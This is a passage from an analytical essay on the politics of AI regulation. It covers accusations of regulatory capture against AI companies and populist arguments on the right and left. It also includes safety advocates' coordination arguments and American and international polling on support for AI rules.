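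The companies also spend against each other. Alex Bores, a Democrat who had promoted AI rules in New York's state assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. A week before the vote, Fortune reported that OpenAI's backers had spent $7.6 million to defeat him and Anthropic had spent $10 million to support him. The total eventually reached $27 million. Bores lost, and the winner told both companies to go away. If AI executives had a common plan to work through the Democratic Party, they would be very unlikely to fight each other over which Democrat to send to Congress.

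Hemingway is closer to the truth about some of them. Strom reproduced a report that Jay Carney, Obama's former press secretary, would lead a project at a venture capital firm to "rebuild bonds" between AI leaders and the Democrats who were demanding new rules. This shows that parts of the industry want friends in the party, but it also implies that the friendship had broken down.

### METR and its donors

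Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside the AI companies, and named METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, as an example. Sacks wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Strom concluded that the companies would be regulating themselves through an organisation that their money supports.

Erickson made the most detailed case about control by companies. He reported that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's announcement belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Anthropic investor who has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. The Wall Street Journal published its story about Coxon 18 minutes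 before Coxon posted. Erickson concluded that Anthropic's owners pay for the movement that wants to regulate Anthropic.

Some of what Erickson found suspicious is ordinary. Newspapers often arrange to publish an exclusive just before an announcement, so the timing shows that Coxon planned his publicity but not that Anthropic did. Erickson also found it suspicious that 76 percent of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but most X users live outside the United States. He also wrongly credited Moskovitz with leading Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, when Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part. Both men are early investors, but Amazon and Google have since invested far more. Tallinn was paying for research on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so his investment can hardly explain his concern.

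The conflict of interest is still real. People who own shares in an AI company and also support its likely inspectors could gain from lenient inspections, whatever their motives. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Even without payment, companies could still have influence through shared donors, friends and former colleagues.

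Accounting had a worse version of the same problem. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress kept outside audits, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to the same client, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Erickson is right that someone should ask who hired the inspector, but this is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose and supervise the inspectors. That would mean more regulation than Amodei's voluntary plan.

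Erickson's argument about who would suffer from regulation also has a gap. He named Meta as the competitor most at risk, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But he also reported that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, while Anthropic had never had a profitable year. Meta can easily afford audits. A restriction on publishing open models could hurt it, but that is a separate policy and needs its own defence.

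Erickson admitted at the end of the column that he had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to connect the events, and that it had written nearly all of the text. Its output supported the view that the events looked like a campaign for regulatory capture, but this proves little, because a model asked to connect suspicious facts will usually do so.

### "Agree not to build it"

The simplest objection is that AI companies may not be sincere about their fears. Hemingway said that if Amodei is afraid of what Anthropic is building, "he has complete control". Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that since they are the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

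A company that stops on its own mostly changes who is in the lead, because its rivals carry on, hire its researchers and take its customers. The public faces roughly the same danger a few months later. Amodei therefore wants several companies to slow down together. Karpf doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace, but agreed with him that commercial incentives produce "a race to the bottom".

But Sacks's advice may conflict with the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. A promise among rivals to delay their next product could easily look like such an agreement. Sacks told the companies to agree and, in the same post, told them to stop asking for protection from that law. Erickson conceded that without the government in the room, the companies' conversation would be "a Sherman Act problem".

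The companies may not need a new exemption, though. The Justice Department can already review a planned arrangement and tell the companies in advance whether it intends to sue. Critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion here. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but unlike Sacks, they also proposed a structure for safety talks.

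Hemingway's question still has some force despite the argument about races. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A joint slowdown might suit the leading company very well. The best evidence of sincerity would be a sacrifice by Anthropic alone. Its decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public is a partial example, since it gave up sales without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

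### Liability in place of approval

Sacks, Strom and Erickson all want the courts to discipline AI companies through lawsuits. Erickson gives the best reason, which is that liability costs the most for companies whose products do the most harm, whereas an audit has a fixed cost. He noticed that Amodei asked for audits and transparency in his essay but did not mention product liability, which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

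This is a fair criticism of the essay, but liability and official oversight can exist together, as they do in the Senate's September draft. The European Union, which has a law on AI safety, will also apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, as Constantin noted. Under strict liability, a maker pays for the harm a defective product causes, even if the maker was careful. Lawsuits work well for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but badly for the kind of catastrophe Ball described, which could cost more than the company is worth.

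### "Broligarchs" and the states

Other Trump supporters saw the lack of rules for the AI industry as the power grab. Mitchell interviewed several of them in January 2026, a month after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Bannon called the dispute "by far the most brutal fight in Washington".

He meant a fight within the right. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, described a populist group that wants to protect jobs, a pro-family group and a national security group, all opposed to a small alliance of libertarians and technology investors. Estes estimated that the first three make up more than 80 percent of Trump's base, but he cited no poll.

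Bannon thought the "Broligarchs" had already captured the government, and said the White House office for technology policy was "basically captive" to them. The evidence is much like Erickson's. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI under Sacks, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that backs Leading the Future. Andreessen had given millions to Trump and praised Sacks in public. In both cases, the connections give people a motive and an opportunity, but they do not prove that the resulting policy is wrong. But anyone who finds Tallinn's donations damning should be at least as worried about Krishnan, because he helped make policy from inside the White House.

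Bannon and his allies also argue that unelected executives are testing a powerful technology on the public without asking. They point first to children. Several families have sued the chatbot company Character.AI, saying that its product contributed to their teenagers' suicides. Andreessen was also a major backer of that company. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, complained that technology companies treat AI as fragile and in need of protection from regulators, when he believes the family is what needs protection. He wanted the White House to create a working group on technology and the family, and a council in which religious Americans could speak to its technology advisers, because, he argued, Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom to answer moral questions for everyone else.

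Bannon himself emphasizes jobs. He said AI was closing off the junior office and technical jobs where people in their twenties start their careers, and blamed this for part of Trump's 42-point fall in approval among the youngest voters over the previous year. Joe Allen, a writer on the same side, doubted that AI could yet replace many workers but expected "drastic" job losses if it kept improving.

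Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has turned the argument into bills. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. Hawley has also proposed banning both trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. Opponents of a slowdown say it would let China win. Hawley and Bannon answer that the companies cannot credibly use China as an excuse when they want to sell it the chips it needs to catch up.

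Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objects most to preemption, the removal of states' authority over AI, which he called "a subsidy to Big Tech" in November 2025. State legislators are closer to voters than a federal agency is, and they were the ones passing laws. Texas, for example, had restricted AI systems that produce sexual images of children. On this view, a federal order that challenges state laws without replacing them takes power from elected officials and leaves it with the companies. Allen hoped that states would "throw sand in the gears".

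Defenders of preemption answer that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on the smallest companies, the same fixed-cost argument Sacks uses against audits. They can add that state legislators are also vulnerable to the industry's political spending. Leading the Future ran advertisements in both Texas and New York, and helped end Bores's run for Congress. Populists do not always oppose a single national rule, but they resist a federal override that gives the public nothing in return. Blackburn's bill would create one federal rulebook with protections for children, creators and conservatives, and Estes thought that everyone in Trump's coalition except the technology donors could support it.

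Bannon wants the president to have the power to approve AI models, but he also says that investors already control the relevant White House office. If he is right, his approval system would give those investors more power. Bannon would presumably reply that Trump should appoint different people, but that would help only while those people stayed in their posts.

### The left-populist case

Greg Casar wants Democrats to become "AI populists". He told an interviewer in 2026 that working people already knew that AI would turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires" and leave millions of others poorer and less free. In September he complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Dahlkamp and Brugger quote both remarks. At a conference in Washington on 15 September, where Bannon also appeared, Casar attacked Leading the Future by name. Sanders told AI executives at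 the same event to stop putting hundreds of millions of dollars into elections, as Janssen (2026) reported in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*.

Their bill goes much further than anything Amodei has asked for. The summary that its sponsors published, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would:

- ban superintelligence permanently, and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place
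- have that agency watch frontier models throughout their development, with a board of AI experts to advise it
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, or with the "corporate death penalty" if the violator is a company
- commit the United States to seeking a ban everywhere else.

It is hard to see this bill as something the AI companies wrote for themselves, although some of their employees support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed it.

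The bill would still give a great deal of power to the state, which populists have their own reasons to be uneasy about. The head of a cabinet agency serves the president, so in 2026 Sanders and Casar would have been giving this power to a Trump appointee. That appointee would have had wide discretion, because the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and officials could argue that some existing models already do. The expert board is also a problem, since many anti-establishment voters distrust experts about as much as they distrust billionaires.

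The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is less concerned with superintelligence than with the control a few companies have over work, public services and daily life. It wants campaigners to make AI "a fight about power, not progress" by showing people how the industry works against their interests and by organising workers. It also proposes a "zero-trust" approach to policy, which does not rely on the companies' good faith. The institute argues that attacks on regulation as bureaucratic and hostile to innovation helped the industry gain power, and that they have reversed American policy and weakened the will to regulate in Europe.

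Many people on the left therefore accept the charge of regulatory capture but draw the opposite conclusion. Sacks sees the companies' influence over the rules as a reason not to have an approval process, while these critics see it as a reason to write stricter rules without the companies' involvement. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mapped how the industry interferes with regulation and how governments go along with it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

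The left is also divided about whether the September alarm was real. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly, and asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws. Erickson, on the right, made a similar point about the companies' losses. This explanation is less convincing for Anthropic, which had two profitable quarters, than for OpenAI, which was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. If Wimbish and Dayen are right, Sanders and Casar have taken an industry's sales pitch too seriously.

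### Populist parties in Europe

There is little evidence on how European populist parties see the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for risky applications and for developers of the most capable general models. A populist could call it a power grab by Brussels or a defence of ordinary people against American companies. Neither argument seems to have become a major populist cause.

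The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The two groups furthest to the right, which included most of the large right-wing populist parties, held more than 120 seats, so most of their members cannot have voted against it. The vote is weak evidence of their views on it, because members vote for large laws for many reasons and some were absent.

Two governments give a better idea of what populists do in office. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, leads a party that many political scientists class as right-wing populist. Under her, Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025 that follows the EU's AI Act and adds prison terms for harmful deepfakes. The same year, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition on people who attended banned events, including Budapest Pride. Digital rights groups argued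 that this broke the AI Act. In Hungary, European rules that a populist might have called a power grab were a possible limit on a populist government's own use of AI.

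## What safety advocates answer and what they concede

Critics such as Hemingway and Sacks told the AI companies that if they fear superintelligence, they should stop building it. Safety advocates answer that one company's restraint achieves little unless a rule also binds its rivals, and that the people who would be hurt in an accident never agreed to the risk. Both arguments imply a need for an authority strong enough to enforce the rule, and some advocates admit that this gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious.

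### Why restraint needs a common rule

The competition between AI companies resembles the prisoner's dilemma, the game theory problem in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. In a hypothetical market worth $100 billion, two companies would get $50 billion each if both raced or both were careful, but a company that raced against a careful rival would get $90 billion. In a catastrophe, both would lose everything.

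| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2% | $49 billion | $49 billion |
| A is careful, B races | 6% | $9.4 billion | $84.6 billion |
| A races, B is careful | 6% | $84.6 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Both race | 10% | $45 billion | $45 billion |

A earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. So both race, which leaves each $4 billion worse off than under a rule that made both be careful and exposes the public to five times the risk.

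If racing added nothing to the danger, the companies would gain nothing from a rule, and their customers would wait longer for better products. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues that a real risk to humanity doesn't prove that everyone would prefer joint restraint, because each side still has to weigh what it would gain and lose. Someone like Strom, who thinks the danger is tiny, can reject the argument without accusing anyone of bad faith.

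The example also shows why a company's support for a rule is poor evidence of its motive. Both companies would welcome this rule because it makes them richer as well as safer, but the members of a cartel would welcome a limit on competition too.

Anthropic's record shows how competition weakens a voluntary promise. In 2023 the company pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

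The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that nobody can slow down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In July, employees of AI laboratories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government for help with tools for a slowdown. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that countries face the same pressure as companies.

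Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, found a real problem behind the claim "We would stop if the others did", even though it is a convenient thing for a company to believe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they pointed out that Anthropic's old pledge had an escape clause for cases where a rival pressed ahead without similar protections. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since the admission would have been expensive. But they faulted the company for letting people think the pledge was binding, and said it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes nothing else can solve the problem.

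Many people who follow Anthropic closely were harsher. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that they believed the company had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. That conclusion supports binding rules, because a company cannot rewrite an inconvenient law by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a good example can lead rivals to follow, but he also wants legislation.

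Karpf applied the same reasoning to the evaluators Amodei invited into Anthropic. Amodei compared them to the supervisors inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicted that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one.

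### Harm to people who never agreed

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. For example, a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the people downstream live with the pollution. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to catastrophic risk, arguing that AI companies collect the gains from stronger models but don't consider the possible harm to everyone else when deciding when to release them. The table above also leaves out this harm, because it counts only what the two companies would lose.

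*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 participants judged the public most vulnerable to AI's dangers, and for most risks they held developers and governments mainly responsible. Even assuming that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for each of 24 risks and above 10 percent for five of them. These figures are judgements, and people who distrust experts will not defer to them. But they can see without the figures that an engineered virus would also kill people who had never used AI.

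Airline passengers face a similar imbalance, since they bear a danger that engineers control. But aviation has inspectors, investigators and courts that put pressure on the engineers, and AI has few equivalents.

Some advocates make this an argument about democracy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." It complains that organised interests have taken part in every stage of AI lawmaking and the public has not. Bannon and Casar could both agree with that. Many libertarians could accept part of it too, because they do not think liberty includes a right to risk a neighbour's life.

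A slowdown would also harm people who never agreed to it. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and a delay in medical AI could mean that other people die before a cure arrives. The consent argument therefore supports letting the public decide more strongly than it supports any particular decision. It counts against companies privately agreeing to slow down as well as against their privately deciding to race.

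### Why the remedy looks like a power grab

For a common rule to work, someone has to define what is too dangerous, check whether companies comply, and stop those that do not. In its policy, Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are good enough. It adds that these third parties should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This answers some of the worry about fixed costs, but not the libertarian objection to official discretion.

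Because a company can move abroad, the argument for regulation also becomes an argument for authority above the national level. *The Tragedy of Productivity* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a global coordinator strong enough to prevent competitive AI development. A singleton could end the race, but it might make one group's control permanent, so the paper warns that "the cure might be worse than the disease". Thiel makes much the same objection in religious language in his lectures.

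The paper considers three gentler remedies:

- Countries could make agreements, though each would fear that the others were secretly building military AI.
- Companies could promise in advance to share any profits above 1 percent of world output, which would make winning less valuable.
- Researchers could prove that a catastrophe would destroy the winner too.

Restraint could work without much enforcement only if there were very strong proof of danger. In the invented example, racing against a careful rival stops being worthwhile only when it carries a risk of about 46 percent. Few people who want regulation would wait for evidence of that much danger.

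*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes dividing authority as a federal constitution does. Central bodies would guard against catastrophes and dangerous concentrations of power, but other institutions would keep powers of their own, because a single authority can fail all at once or lose legitimacy when it makes a mistake. This division reduces the danger of concentrated power but does not remove it, since the central bodies would still need enough power to stop a large company.

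### Ngo's criticism from inside the field

Richard Ngo thinks safety advocates have brought some of the hostility on themselves. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its worries when hiring and awarding grants, and tries to keep some research and models from the public. Ngo accepted that every movement does some of this, but he thought this one did more because its members feel unusual urgency, care a great deal about effectiveness and concentrate on elites.

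Outsiders cannot check whether someone wants power for good reasons, so they often ignore the stated reasons and look at who would end up stronger. Ngo considers this sensible, because people so often invent arguments to justify taking power. He expects power struggles over AI to get harder as more people realise how valuable control of it is, because people who are very good at winning power will join in.

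He recommended work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much control. He also wanted advocates to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about their competence. Above all, he wanted advocates to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. People with that attitude try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them want more control.

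Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and he added a disclosure only after readers on LessWrong complained. One compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners. Another objected that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring far more power than any company had ever held. Their complaint about disclosure was fair, and Erickson asks the same kind of question about safety advocates' employers and motives.

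Some readers argued that people don't gain power by asking the government to restrict AI. Ngo replied that most proposals would have safety people decide which models to allow. He is right about a law that gives that job to organisations the safety field already runs, but much less right about one that gives it to career officials or a court.

Ngo blamed advocates' attacks on open models for turning the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, from anonymous social media accounts into a political force. He mentioned principled libertarians who had moved towards them in opposing SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. A commenter disputed this, saying that people who want maximum speed would have fought any slowdown, however politely its supporters proposed it. Both can be true, because advocates may have won the accelerationists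 allies without creating the disagreement.

Will Aldred, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that advocates should get better at winning power struggles. This might pass a bill, but it would prove the critics' point. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gave it a score of zero because they thought Ngo had underestimated American partisanship. The reviewer thought any issue that becomes prominent will divide the parties unless the country changes its electoral system, so advocates must choose how much polarisation to accept in return for attention.

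In a talk in Boston before the 2024 election, Ngo described two fears about AI. People who fear anarchy imagine terrorists with biological weapons and want central control, while people who fear concentrated power imagine a few officials or companies controlling everyone and want AI spread widely. He associated the first fear with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and thought both were reasonable. His model for reconciling them was the US Constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He said that an agency that can simply approve or veto models would not be enough, and that the checks on regulators need to get stronger as AI becomes more powerful. He admitted he had no finished design.

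Ngo's audience found the party labels too simple. One reader pointed out that the American left also fears concentrated power, as its campaigns to break up technology companies show. Others thought his attack on environmentalism, which he used as a warning to the safety movement, sounded like a partisan talking point. His talk was about bridging a political divide, but it made some listeners wonder which side he was on. Ngo said that he was on the right himself and conceded that the example had probably gone too far.

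### Two plans for avoiding party politics

A plan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum would have experts settle as much as possible before the parties take sides. Its author modeled it on the handling of ozone depletion, because clear measurements and the industry's cooperation helped keep that issue from becoming partisan. It recommends forums where experts and sometimes ordinary citizens work through the problem, standard tests of AI models, and briefings for both parties. AI companies would report accidents to a confidential database like the one for American aviation. Advocates would neither merge with the AI ethics movement, which many people associate with the left, nor appear to oppose it.

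The author called these suggestions tentative, and the plan assumed that the parties had not yet taken clear positions, which is much less true after the 2026 midterms. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, sees a further problem. He argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 politicians wanted someone to explain a new technology to them, but that they now have their own opinions and treat safety experts more like other lobbyists.

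*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that AI safety is political but argues that its advocates should avoid all other politics. If an astronomer found an asteroid that might hit the Earth, then kept posting about zoning reform between television appearances, people would start to doubt the warning. The essay recommends that safety organisations take no position on anything except AI, that their public figures keep their other causes private, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

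Commenters on LessWrong objected to treating the left as just another audience. One expected AI to produce a dictatorship before it killed anyone, and wanted the AI safety movement to worry more about laws that would restrict AI to a powerful few. Cross-party alliances also have limits. Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that the coalition against a ban on state AI laws was broad enough to include both Democratic convention delegates and Breitbart editors, but he thought it was much better at blocking bills than at agreeing on one.

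Both plans might reassure someone whose distrust is partisan. Hemingway sees the AI companies as allies of the Democrats, so a Republican champion would at least be harder to reconcile with her view. The plans offer little to Karpf, who accepts that the race is dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere. Karpf says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. The company has already abandoned its pause pledge, which makes his objection hard to dismiss. Amodei's silence on immigration or housing would not change Karpf's mind, and a forum where AI companies help write the standards would confirm his fear.

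Confidential reporting could also backfire with people who suspect collusion. Pilots trust the aviation database partly because it is run by NASA instead of the FAA, which can punish them. An AI database would need an operator independent of both the companies and their regulator, and the public would need to see at least a summary of the accidents.

Keeping quiet about other causes has a similar drawback, because a suspicious person will want to know what they are. William the Kiwi, another commenter on Ngo's essay, instead advised advocates to say why they want influence, reveal their biases and offer to answer uncomfortable questions. *The current AI strategic landscape* likewise recommends that left-wing and right-wing advocates be open about their own politics and not pretend to share each other's. Openness lets listeners allow for a speaker's bias, but disclosing a financial interest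 does not remove it.

Karpf wants the government to do the enforcing. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively. Government enforcement would take the choice of inspector away from Anthropic, as Karpf asks, but it would also give a federal agency more power, which libertarians fear.

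## Do distrustful voters oppose AI rules?

For Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), pollsters asked 2,257 likely American voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate business too much or too little, and asked the same about AI. Most Republicans feared too much regulation of business but too little regulation of AI.

| More worried that the government will | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
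|---|---|---|---|---|
| regulate business too much | 45% | 27% | 61% | 43% |
| not regulate business enough | 44% | 65% | 25% | 47% |
| regulate AI too much | 21% | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| not regulate AI enough | 68% | 71% | 62% | 71% |

A voter who dislikes regulation in general may still want it for AI. Among Republicans, 61 percent feared too much regulation of business and 62 percent feared too little regulation of AI, so at least 23 percent held both views. Democrats were 40 points more likely than Republicans to fear too little regulation of business, but only 9 points more likely to fear too little regulation of AI.

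Demand Progress is a progressive group that has campaigned against preemption, and the order of its questions may have helped its case. Respondents first said whether they trusted technology companies to prioritise safety (58 percent of Republicans did not) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy. They probably had the companies in mind when they answered the question about regulating AI. But the question about business came straight afterwards, and most Republicans still gave the usual conservative answer to it.

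### Other American polls

Pollsters have since found Republican majorities with several other questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May. Two more surveys came out shortly before the midterms. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) describes a University of Southern California study. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned a poll of 750 Republican voters in May for its *National Tracking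 Poll* (2026).

| Survey | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | There should be more regulation of AI | 61% | 74% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026 | Government does too little to regulate AI | 68% | 86% |
| ARI, May 2026 | The law should require independent testing of the most advanced AI | 71% | not asked |
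| Balara, May 2026 | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 77% | 83% |

Republicans were less supportive than Democrats in every poll that asked both, by 6 to 22 points. The smallest Republican majority was on a question that did not mention regulation, and a libertarian could easily think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law about it. Few people opposed regulation outright. Only 12 percent of all respondents told Navigator they wanted less of it, and even among frequent AI users, 62 percent wanted more.

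### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

Many Americans want the federal government to regulate AI but doubt that it can. In a January poll by Fox News (2026), 63 percent of registered voters had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023. In the May poll that Balara reported, 77 percent called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Unless opinion changed a great deal in four months, at least 40 percent of voters held both views.

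Distrustful voters may support AI rules because they trust the companies even less than the government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin asked 2,980 people whether they trusted various institutions to do what was best for society in the development of data centres. Seventy-one percent did not trust big technology companies at all, compared with 59 percent for the national government. Distrust of the companies was also a key predictor of wanting regulation. People who distrust both may prefer a clumsy regulator to none, a view closer to Greg Casar's than to David Sacks's. The trust questions were about data centres, though, and people may judge the same institutions differently on dangerous models.

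Confidence in government also seems to depend on who runs it. In January 2026, with Trump in office, Fox News found that 57 percent of people who support his MAGA movement were confident that the federal government could regulate AI, as were 52 percent of people who call themselves very conservative. One might expect these voters to be among the most suspicious of Washington. Overall confidence had barely changed since 2023, but Republicans may have gained confidence after Trump took office while Democrats lost it. The poll cannot confirm this, but it does show that trust in government is a poor measure of anti-establishment orientation. Someone can believe that a corrupt elite controls the country and still trust a president who promises to fight it.

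### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people who distrust government are more likely to oppose AI rules. They surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. India had the lowest average, 4.77, which was still above the midpoint of 4.

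The researchers then estimated how several traits related to support, holding the others constant. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support. People with high trust in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Support also rose with age, education, income and knowledge of AI.

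This is good evidence against the idea that people who distrust government tend to reject AI rules, but it is less conclusive about anti-establishment voters. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, none of which is about corrupt elites. They also pooled the data from all seven countries, which could hide a link that exists only in the United States. They label the analysis exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

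The main part of their study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The aim was either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation.
- The rules would come from either government authorities or technology firms.
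- They would apply either nationally or internationally.

Because the features were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. A safety aim raised it by 12.5 percentage points, while the other two features, government authorship and international scope, each raised it by about 3 points.

Americans also preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules. The Fox News poll in May found a similar overall result, but the parties differed. About six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while about six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. Peter Thiel's fear of global control may therefore appeal more to Republican voters than Sacks's opposition to an approval process does.

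Support for government was weaker than support for safety. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms. People with low trust in government preferred it to firms less strongly than people with high trust did. Distrust therefore seems to affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points larger among the non-elites. The effect of government authorship was 8.6 points larger among the elites, a gap three times the average preference for government in the whole sample. Ordinary people who ask for protection are therefore not necessarily asking for a powerful agency.

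The experiment gave libertarians little to choose from, because the only alternative to government was to let technology firms write the rules. Respondents could not choose courts, insurers or no new rules. But they also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features received favourable ratings on average, so few people seem to have been choosing between two proposals they disliked.

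### Britain, Spain and American individualists

British researchers found equally broad support. In *BSA 42*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. They placed respondents on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales, then compared the third at each end.

| Would make them more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
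|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that ban some uses and guide the rest | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Assurance that a government regulator finds the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

The libertarian third liked laws more than the authoritarian third did, but the British scale that defines these groups is mostly about tradition, punishment and obedience, so someone at its libertarian end may well want a large welfare state. An American-style libertarian would probably score as libertarian on this scale and right-wing on the left-right scale, and the researchers did not report on that combination.

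The question also covered laws that restrain the state. Sixty-one percent of the libertarian third worried that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 47 percent of the authoritarian third. Some people in the libertarian third may have been thinking of limits on the police when they said laws would reassure them. In every group, a regulator's approval reassured fewer people than laws did, by 13 to 19 points. This fits the libertarian objection to official discretion, although the British study did not collect people's reasons.

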